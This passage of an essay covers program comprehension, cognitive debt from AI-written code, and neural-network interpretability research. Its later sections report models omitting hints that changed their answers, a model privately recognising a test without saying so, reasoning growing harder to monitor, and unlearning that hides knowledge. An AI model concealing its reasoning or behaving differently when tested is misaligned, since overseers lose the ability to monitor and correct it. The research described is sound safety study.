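Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks Naur was "dead wrong" about reviving programs. His *In defense of not understanding your codebase* gives two reasons. First, a team can't simply rewrite a large system, because users depend on thousands of special cases, too many for anyone to list. Successful rewrites replace one small piece at a time, so the team has to be able to change the old system anyway. Second, large companies regularly revive programs that nobody there knows any more because a few people left at the wrong moment. Goedecke has taken over such programs himself by following one path through the code from start to finish, then branching out, making careful changes as he went.

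Goedecke also argues that in a big enough program everyone works with a theory that is partly wrong. No colleague has perfect understanding, so, in his view, an engineer has to make her best guess and deal with the consequences. He regards an accurate theory as one good thing among many, which companies reasonably trade for speed or legal compliance. He allows that Naur may have been right about the programs of 1985. GCC, a widely used compiler, grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to more than 14 million in 2015.

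Jani Hartikainen replied in August on his blog, CodeUtopia, with *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). He accepts that engineers can learn an abandoned program and build a working mental model of it, but denies that they have recovered its theory, because they can't learn from the code what its authors were thinking. He suggests that Naur's advice to start again might suit single modules better than whole systems. He also wonders whether Goedecke should have called most engineers' theories incomplete rather than incorrect.

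An engineer who doesn't know how the payment service recognises duplicates has an incomplete theory and may well ask, but one who wrongly believes that it compares dates has an incorrect theory and sees no reason to ask. Goedecke's advice to make an educated guess is much safer for the engineer whose theory is only incomplete.

Naur and Goedecke disagree less than Goedecke suggests about whether a new team can revive a program's theory. Naur wrote that a revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the code, so he accepted that a new team could build one. Goedecke's experience does contradict Naur's advice to start again, at least for large programs.

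Hartikainen defends Naur's claim that reviving a dead program is impossible by arguing that anyone who knows about web applications already knows part of the theory of any particular one. But if that partial knowledge is enough to keep a program alive, hardly any program is ever completely dead, and Naur's claim applies to almost nothing.

A company that inherits a program needs people who can predict what it will do and change it safely, even if they don't know exactly what its original developers were thinking. Researchers could test whether newcomers can learn to do this from code and documents, using a set of programs whose developers have moved on but are willing to help. One new team would get only the code and documents, a second could also question the developers, and a third would write a new program. All three teams would then make the same series of changes. The developers would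 judge whether each change to the old code fitted the design, without knowing which team had made it.

If Naur is right, the first team's changes will work, but the program's original programmers will see them as patches, and each change will take longer than the last. Rewriting the program will also take no more work than reviving it. If Goedecke is right, the first team will fall behind the second for a few months and then catch up, while the third will still be discovering special cases.

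Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. The 128 GitHub projects that survived give Goedecke some support, but the new maintainers had often used the software already, so they may have known part of its theory. The number of surviving projects also does not measure the quality of their later changes.

### Cognitive debt

The dispute has become more urgent because programmers now use AI to write code that they may never have understood. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hastily written code to a loan, because it saves time at first but creates more work the longer it goes unfixed. Programmers call this technical debt. Storey (2026) adds two other kinds of debt in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*.

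| | Where it lies | What is missing | In the billing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical debt** | The code | A structure that is easy to change | Three copies of the code that calculates a charge, so that every price change needs three edits |
| **Cognitive debt** | The people | A shared understanding of how the program works and why | Nobody knows that restarting the job after a crash can charge everyone twice |
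| **Intent debt** | Documents, tests and other records | A usable record of the program's goals, limits and reasons | No document mentions that customers may buy two subscriptions on the same day |

The kinds of debt can occur separately. For example, AI may produce code that has little technical debt but that no one on the team understands. The kinds can also make one another worse, since a newcomer who finds no record of the reasons behind the code can't understand the program accurately, and someone who understands it poorly writes worse code.

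Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, noticed the problem in a course on entrepreneurship. By the seventh or eighth week, one team of students could hardly make a simple change without breaking something. They blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, she found that no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. This is only one team, and Storey made the diagnosis afterwards. She concedes that the code may have been messy too, so it is unclear whether the trouble came from the code or from the team's loss of understanding.

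Some readers told Storey that cognitive debt was just a new name for poor engineering, and that clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle but replied that AI changes the incentives, because new code now takes so little effort to produce that a program can grow faster than even a disciplined team can understand it.

Storey expects a team to share enough understanding of a program to change it safely, but she doesn't expect any one person to understand the whole program. Her definition of cognitive debt, the gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of it, doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, measure the gap against the understanding that the team needs for its present or future work. Their definition is easier to use.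 For example, a team that generates a chart for one meeting and then deletes the program has no cognitive debt, however little of the program it understood.

### Finding errors in code written with AI

The most direct experiment so far appeared in November. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The three tasks were to remove the final line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. The researchers rotated the tasks so that none was always paired with the same condition.

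The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about comprehension, because participants might then have studied their code unusually hard. Once the programs had passed a set of tests, an experimenter secretly put four errors into each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants then had to find the errors. They also searched for five errors in a program they had never seen, a ready-made solution to the third task.

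| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last row adjust for the task, the order and the participants' experience. People took about 22 percent less time per error in code they had written alone than in code they had written with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38 percent, so the difference may be very small. The difference between code written with AI and unseen code is much clearer. People took about 52 percent less time per error in code they had written with AI, so they had evidently learned something from prompting the chatbot and fitting its answers into their programs.

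Participants also wrote programs much faster with the AI chatbot, taking 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with almost 25 minutes without it. Searching for errors took them only half a minute longer. But they missed more errors, about one extra for every three programs, and in a real project, dealing with one of those might take far more than the ten minutes saved.

The experiment may not have measured understanding. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent for code written with AI, but someone can notice that a line has changed without knowing what the line does. They had also spent ten minutes longer on the code they wrote alone, so the extra time may explain part of the benefit. The programs were tiny, participants looked for the errors in the same session, and the chatbot used a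 small open model with its reasoning mode turned off. A better model might leave people with less to correct, and so less reason to read the code.

Participants who kept more of the chatbot's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find errors. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only a lead for further work. All the participants interviewed agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. But when participants rated their understanding of the two programs they had just written, 18 of 33 gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher.

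Other experiments point in roughly the same direction. In Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Oertel and colleagues also summarise a study in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent, which writes and edits files by itself, knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. That matters because agents do more of the work than the chatbot in the November experiment did. However, an experiment with 21 people found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI.

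### What practitioners report

All these experiments tested individuals, within hours or days at most. Cognitive debt in Storey's sense belongs to a team and builds up over months, and there is much less evidence about this kind of debt. Tavantzis and colleagues, who include Storey, looked for signs of it in what software engineers had published about their own work. They selected 76 sources from 135 candidates. The selected sources date from February 2025 to September 2026, and most are articles by practitioners.

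The writers describe debt that stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass, until someone has to change the program or explain it. One wrote that a ten-minute fix can become a "four-hour forensic investigation" when no one understands the system. Others described engineers who avoid parts of a program they no longer trust, and reviewers who approve changes they haven't fully read.

These accounts show what form the problem takes but not how common it is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find engineers who had used AI for a year without trouble. Many of the sources were also responses to Storey's first post on the subject, so their agreement with her is not independent evidence.

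Some of the practitioners limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting. Others won't accept code until its author can explain how it works, how it can fail and why they chose that approach, and one has set up an AI agent to quiz developers before it lets them save a change. Several suggest writing down the reasons for each decision, which would reduce intent debt, but such records help only if people keep connecting them to the work. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that a plan may stay in a team's files after its significance has changed. None of these remedies has been tested in a controlled trial with real teams.

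### The last person who understood

People who are relaxed about AI-written code often point out that developers have always built on things they didn't understand, such as compilers, processors and libraries written by other people. They also note that developers copied solutions from websites long before AI could write them.

The best-known answer is in a comment that another reader attributes to the business strategist Simon Wardley, posted under *Nobody knows how the whole system works*. An executive who never looks at code relies on managers, who rely on engineers, and some of these people understand the code or could work it out. The executive has delegated only her attention. The commenter argues that with AI-written code "the delegation has extended to comprehension", and nobody she relies on understands the code or could work it out.

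An engineer can safely use a library she doesn't understand because its maintainers understand it and she can report faults to them. If she accepts generated code without studying it, there is nobody who understands it and can take her report. The truck factor of that code is zero from the start, although Avelino's method would put it at one, because GitHub normally credits code to whoever submitted it.

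But some of the chain remains. Many engineers do study the code they generate, and the participants in the November experiment understood theirs much better than code they had never seen. Chains also broke before AI, as with the module whose philosophy nobody remembered and the programs Goedecke took over. Engineers could often repair them by reading the code, and they can read generated code too, because it is ordinary source code.

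A team can also ask an AI model to explain or repair the code. The comment dismisses such explanations as merely plausible, and some may be. The team can test them as a manager would test the operator, by asking for predictions about new situations. A model that passes may be a good substitute for an absent colleague when something breaks, but it can't supply a reason that no one ever had. If an engineer wrote the rule about identifiers, a successor may be able to call her and ask why. If a model wrote it and nobody questioned it, people may never have decided what should happen to customers who buy two subscriptions, and a later reader can't tell whether the rule was meant to protect them.

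The greatest difference from the past is probably how fast code is written. Suppose a team can understand 2,000 new lines of code a week. If it writes 1,500, it keeps up. If AI raises this to 6,000, the team falls behind by 4,000 lines a week, and after half a year the program contains 104,000 lines that no one has understood, over half the size of Naur's monitoring system. Goedecke's way of reviving a program, one path at a time, works when the program doesn't change for long enough, but it would be hard to catch up with a program that grows faster than he can read.

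How much this matters depends on which lines they are. Practitioners in the October study single out the code that handles payments, logins and data deletion as code people should understand for themselves. Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. For the billing program, that understanding would be lost when that person left, so a second engineer should also be able to predict what happens when the job crashes and restarts.

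## Do the developers of a neural network understand it?

Engineers can't read an AI model the way they can read the code it writes, even if they built the model and can look up every number in it.

Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, sets out what developers do know. A large language model consists of matrices, which are tables of numbers, stacked in a fairly simple way. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. They start with random numbers, called weights, and a training program then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

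new weight = old weight − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicted the text, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the loss grows as that weight grows. The small number *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times for billions of weights.

Developers understand the training program much as Naur's group A understood its compiler. They can explain why it is built as it is and change it sensibly. But that program produces a second one, the trained network, which nobody designed. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and leaves no record of what each weight is for. Even the programmers of a patchwork program once knew why they had added each patch. Nobody has ever had the theory of a newly trained network, so it has never been alive in Naur's sense.

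Developers mostly don't know which computations in a neural network produce a particular behaviour. When Gyges asked the model Claude for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter, Claude wrote one. Gyges knew that Claude had written it in response to the request, and that its training data included poems and writing about bees, but could not say how the matrices had produced it. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that the company's researchers understood the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behaviour they saw.

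The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can describe an information-processing system: its task, the procedure it follows, and the machinery that carries out the procedure. For the billing program, the task is to charge each subscriber once a night, the procedure is the steps that the three engineers wrote, and the machinery is the processor's instructions. The developers of a language model know its task and its machinery, but they don't know most of its procedure, which is where an engineer would look for the cause of a fault.

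Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Axios' *The scariest AI reality* quotes him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said the year before that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". Amodei overstated the contrast if he meant that developers had always understood their creations, since Weizenbaum had denied this in 1972. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that no one had ever understood a neural network's procedure, even while making it.

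### The argument from software

Langdon's reply to Welsh contains the beginnings of an argument that neural networks raise no new problem. Here is a fuller version:

1. Nobody fully understands a large program.
2. People rely on large programs responsibly all the same.
3. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, in the same sense that nobody fully understands a large program.
4. If people can responsibly rely on programs that they fail to understand in this sense, they can responsibly rely on networks too.
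5. So the fact that nobody fully understands large networks raises no new problem.

Premise 1 is true, but mainly because "fully" is such a high standard. Premise 2 is true of many programs, but it leaves out the reasons. A bank can rely on old software because the software has done similar work for years, staff test every change, and someone can usually trace a fault. Airlines had no such assurance about MCAS on the 737 MAX, and relying on it was a mistake. Premise 4 therefore needs the condition that the network has a comparable record and tests, and that its developers can find and repair its faults about as well. Developers can test a network as often as they like, so the main doubt is whether they can find and repair its faults, which depends on premise 3.

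A short exchange on an internet forum in 2015 contains the main objection to premise 3. One contributor doubted that any one person still understood the kernel of the Linux operating system, because it was too big. The reply was that one person can create a neural network and not understand it, which is "not like the Linux kernel at all". Someone then corrected this, saying that the person would need a powerful optimiser, because a network built by hand could only be small and simple. Someone also claimed that people can understand the kernel piece by piece, but not a network.

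Someone answered that the units of a network are simple too, and that they understood them as well as they understood a 16-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers. But knowing how an adder works doesn't tell an engineer whether the processor around it is sending out bills or playing chess. To understand a system piece by piece, she needs pieces whose function she can describe in terms of the system's task. The kernel has such pieces because programmers divided it up so that different people could work on it. If a maintainer leaves, her successor can read the code for one kind of printer without reading the rest. The training program wasn't written to divide a network this way, and would spread a function over a thousand neurons as readily as put it in one if that lowered the loss equally well.

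testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes an influential comparison from the early days of interpretability. Researchers hoped to take a network apart as a programmer might turn a "binary", the form of a program that the computer runs, back into readable source code. However, a programmer who does this knows that a readable version once existed, because somebody wrote it. For a neural network, no readable version ever existed, and researchers have to find out whether there can be one.

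Defenders of premise 3 can reply that this comparison makes software seem better understood than it is. DEC's engineers had trouble predicting what a new XCON rule would do, and Goedecke thinks that everyone who works on a big program has a partly mistaken theory of it. These are fair points, but software like this is what engineers least like to depend on. If a network is like a program that nobody dares to change, we have reason to worry about both.

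The better reply is that the parts of a network may turn out to be readable. Whether they are is a factual question, and researchers made considerable progress on it in 2026.

### Neurons with one job

The parts most often in dispute are neurons, units that combine the numbers they receive into a single number, called an activation. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to do unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

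Researchers therefore trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into "features" that each stood for one thing. This sometimes worked very well. Gyges recalls that researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, after which Claude mentioned the bridge in conversations where it made no sense. But the separated version was a poor copy of the original, so researchers who studied the features could not be sure how much of the network they had missed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

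In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this detour had been unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret.

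For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models and the tools both differ, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

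The 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two or three. He warns that the figure is only a rough guide.

Hill may have been too pessimistic in calling the search for meaningful nodes misguided. He pointed out that people once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and that it would be astonishing to find a network with nodes for those. He saw no better reason to expect nodes for the concepts modern people favour. But his own discussion of language suggests a reason to expect them in language models. People wrote the text from which these models learn, so the models' internal structure may well reflect how people divide up the world. There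 is less reason to expect readable neurons in a network trained on measurements of stars or proteins.

### Testing the descriptions

A plausible description of a neuron can be wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results that seemed to show it responding to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that the same problem occurs with neural networks. Several popular methods, including some that test causes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

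In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token through only some groups of its neurons. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in ordinary language. The researchers then tested the descriptions by using them to make predictions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether a neuron will fire on a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
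| Switch the neuron off and put back the strong activations that the description predicts | Repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair |
| Write new text that fires the neuron | Fired it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "something about geography" would often distinguish the right passage from random text. Writing new text is harder, because the writer has to predict how the neuron will respond to it. Tigges and colleagues also found that the strongest activations matter most, since switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

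Other researchers reached similar conclusions about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse as the features of an autoencoder. They used this to trace circuits, the groups of connected neurons behind a behaviour, without training a second model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still add unrelated concepts on different occasions, but the context can then show a researcher which one it is adding.

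The networks are still very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models has to keep for each token so that the loss rises by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token is about twenty times as high.

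| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and these form about 41 billion pairs, compared with 19 million for XCON's rules. In the model Goodfire studied, Tigges and colleagues kept about 8 percent of the active neurons, not counting one group they left untouched because every token passes through it. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, including this group raises the share to about 18 percent, so the model looks less sparse.

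### From neurons to behaviour

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Newsroom America also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

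One can accept both Cammarata's 90 percent and something like Hilton's 0.01 percent, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can name. Hilton is estimating how much people understand about how the whole model works, and there is no agreed unit for that, so his figure is best read as an informed judgment. Similarly, the engineers in the billing office could describe every part of the program correctly, but none of them foresaw the double charge.

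Small errors in the descriptions also add up. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, and each description has an independent 90 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. If each description has a 99 percent chance, the chance that all are right is about 37 percent. These figures are pessimistic, because an explanation can survive some errors. But they show why high scores for the descriptions of individual neurons don't guarantee a high score for the explanation of the behaviour.

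Averages can hide the cases that matter most. A 2.9 percent rise in loss is averaged over a great deal of text, so a model's rarest behaviour hardly affects it. A description of the billing program that is accurate on 364 nights of the year would score very well by this measure. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, once suggested that most of a network's features might be so rare that researchers could never find them. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes the passage, in which he called these features a kind of "dark matter". He was writing about autoencoders, and the research on neurons may ease his worry, but Cammarata himself acknowledges that much depends on how weak activations and combinations of neurons behave.

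The J-lens, a newer tool that Anthropic's researchers use to translate internal signals into words, is also far from complete. In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes the researchers as saying that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude's internal processing.

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has turned to catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output and finding the causes of unwanted actions. Lindsey explains that safety work needs these results now, so the team isn't conceding that complete understanding is impossible. The change does suggest that the team can be useful long before it understands networks completely.

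### Is a complete explanation impossible?

Some writers think that no amount of research will produce a full explanation. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules would completely describe its behaviour on every input.
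3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies rules written down from experts' knowledge.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng bases step 4 on history. XCON and other expert systems of the 1980s were indeed much weaker than today's language models. But people wrote those systems by interviewing experts, and their failures don't show that every possible set of rules would fail. A complete set already exists, since a computer runs a language model by following instructions such as "multiply this number by that one". Anyone can read a single instruction, and together the instructions reproduce the model's behaviour exactly.

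Cheng could object that billions of such instructions are not human-readable because nobody can take them all in. By that standard, XCON's 6,200 rules would hardly be human-readable either. The argument works only if "human-readable" has a stricter meaning for language models than for expert systems.

Step 2 also sets too high a standard for an explanation. Someone can explain why a model made a particular mistake without being able to predict its output on every other input. And the conclusion in Cheng's title is stronger than the proof supports. Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a model can do, researchers might still explain many of its valuable abilities one at a time. Cheng agrees that partial explanations are worth having, because they can reduce the most dangerous gaps in people's knowledge.

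Cheng also argues that describing a network always loses something, because human language and logic are made of separate symbols while a network is continuous. But mathematicians describe continuous curves exactly with short formulas, and a network on a computer consists of numbers with a finite number of digits.

A more modest argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a network may have no correct explanation much simpler than itself. Hyperdimensional cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the quickest way to find the result of some processes is to run them, even for someone who knows all the rules. Cheng mentions a similar theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. Gyges predicts that as developers make networks more efficient, the shortest correct explanation of a network may eventually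 be the network itself.

These arguments limit how completely anyone can predict a network, but they don't rule out understanding it. Physicists can predict the temperature at which Weinberg's glass of water will boil, even though nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in it. But we can't tell from the theorem which inputs a simple explanation gets wrong. They could be inputs that nobody cares about or ones on which the model does something dangerous.

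### A model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can write a fluent explanation of how it works, but the explanation may not match its computation. Researchers have compared the two for addition. Gyges reports that language models seem to add by representing numbers as positions on a circle or helix and combining the rotations. For example, turning a ten-position dial from 0 by three places and then seven brings it back to 0, the last digit of 73 + 37. But when a user asks the model how it got 110, it writes that it added the digits and carried the one.

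The reply correctly explains why 73 + 37 is 110, but it is false as an account of what happened inside the model. The model learned from text written by people who carry digits, so it can describe carrying whether or not it uses that method itself. People can also be wrong about how their own skills work, as the fire lieutenant was when he credited his to extrasensory perception.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often models fail to mention a hint that changed their answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

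More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers can try to find information in a model's activations that its output doesn't mention. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the description omits something important, the second copy can't rebuild them accurately. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6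 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model took the situation to be a test, although its output didn't mention this. They confirmed their case studies by other methods.

That confirmation matters because the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true. The two copies could in principle learn to use ordinary words as a private code. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

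Viswanath used the same method on the model Llama-70B after inserting concepts directly into its activations. When Viswanath inserted the part of a concept that the J-lens doesn't cover, the model denied that anything was there, but the insertion still affected its behaviour. This is one person's experiment, reported on a forum. If the result holds up, a model can be sincere in any ordinary sense of the word and still describe its own workings inaccurately.

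A model's account of its reasoning can therefore count as an explanation if it is correct, but developers can't tell whether it is correct from the account alone. They have to test the account's predictions, as with the operator in the billing office. Unlike the operator's manager, they can also change the part of the network that the account mentions and see whether the behaviour changes as the account predicts. The model's claim that it "carries the one" would fail this test, because the network would have no carrying step to switch off.

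### Could researchers understand a network together?

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Suppose researchers had an accurate description of each one. If 100 people divided the neurons among themselves and each studied ten every working day, they would need more than five years. AI agents can write the descriptions much faster, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but most of the descriptions may then go unread. By Zhu and colleagues' definition, such a collection adds to a group's understanding only if people can use it.

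Dividing a network's neurons among researchers would also leave them with many connections to discover. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention "John". A specialist in computer security and a specialist in religion might each study this neuron without realising that they were studying the same one. Since a fact usually depends on many neurons, several researchers might each know only a small part of how the model recalls it.

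Some of what a team needs may be easier to provide than this suggests.

| What a team needs | How researchers might provide it for a network |
|---|---|
| Known interfaces | Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so people who study different layers can compare notes |
| A map of who knows what | An index could list who has studied each neuron and in which contexts |
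| Someone responsible for interactions | Some researchers would trace whole circuits, as Arora and colleagues did, and leave single neurons to others |
| A habit of asking | Before relying on a description, researchers would ask whether anyone has seen the neuron do something else |

Interfaces are the weakest point. Software engineers can agree on an interface and then rewrite the parts to respect it, but researchers have to work with whatever structure a network already has. When developers train a new version, their records of the old one may no longer apply.

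Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who researches AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, hopes that tools, perhaps AI tools, can break a solution that physicists can't follow into manageable pieces. At least one person would also have to grasp how the pieces fit together, unless a team can understand something that none of its members understands. The article also describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters learn ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program based on a neural network, by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely.

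The grandmasters learned some of what AlphaZero had learned about chess. A developer also needs to know how a network will behave when it goes wrong. In one test of this, some researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that studying neurons helps auditors find such behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents given the written descriptions of activations did better on a similar test than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the behaviour.

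Repairing a network is a more demanding test of whether its developers understand it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Developers who looked only at the models' answers would have thought the repair had worked.
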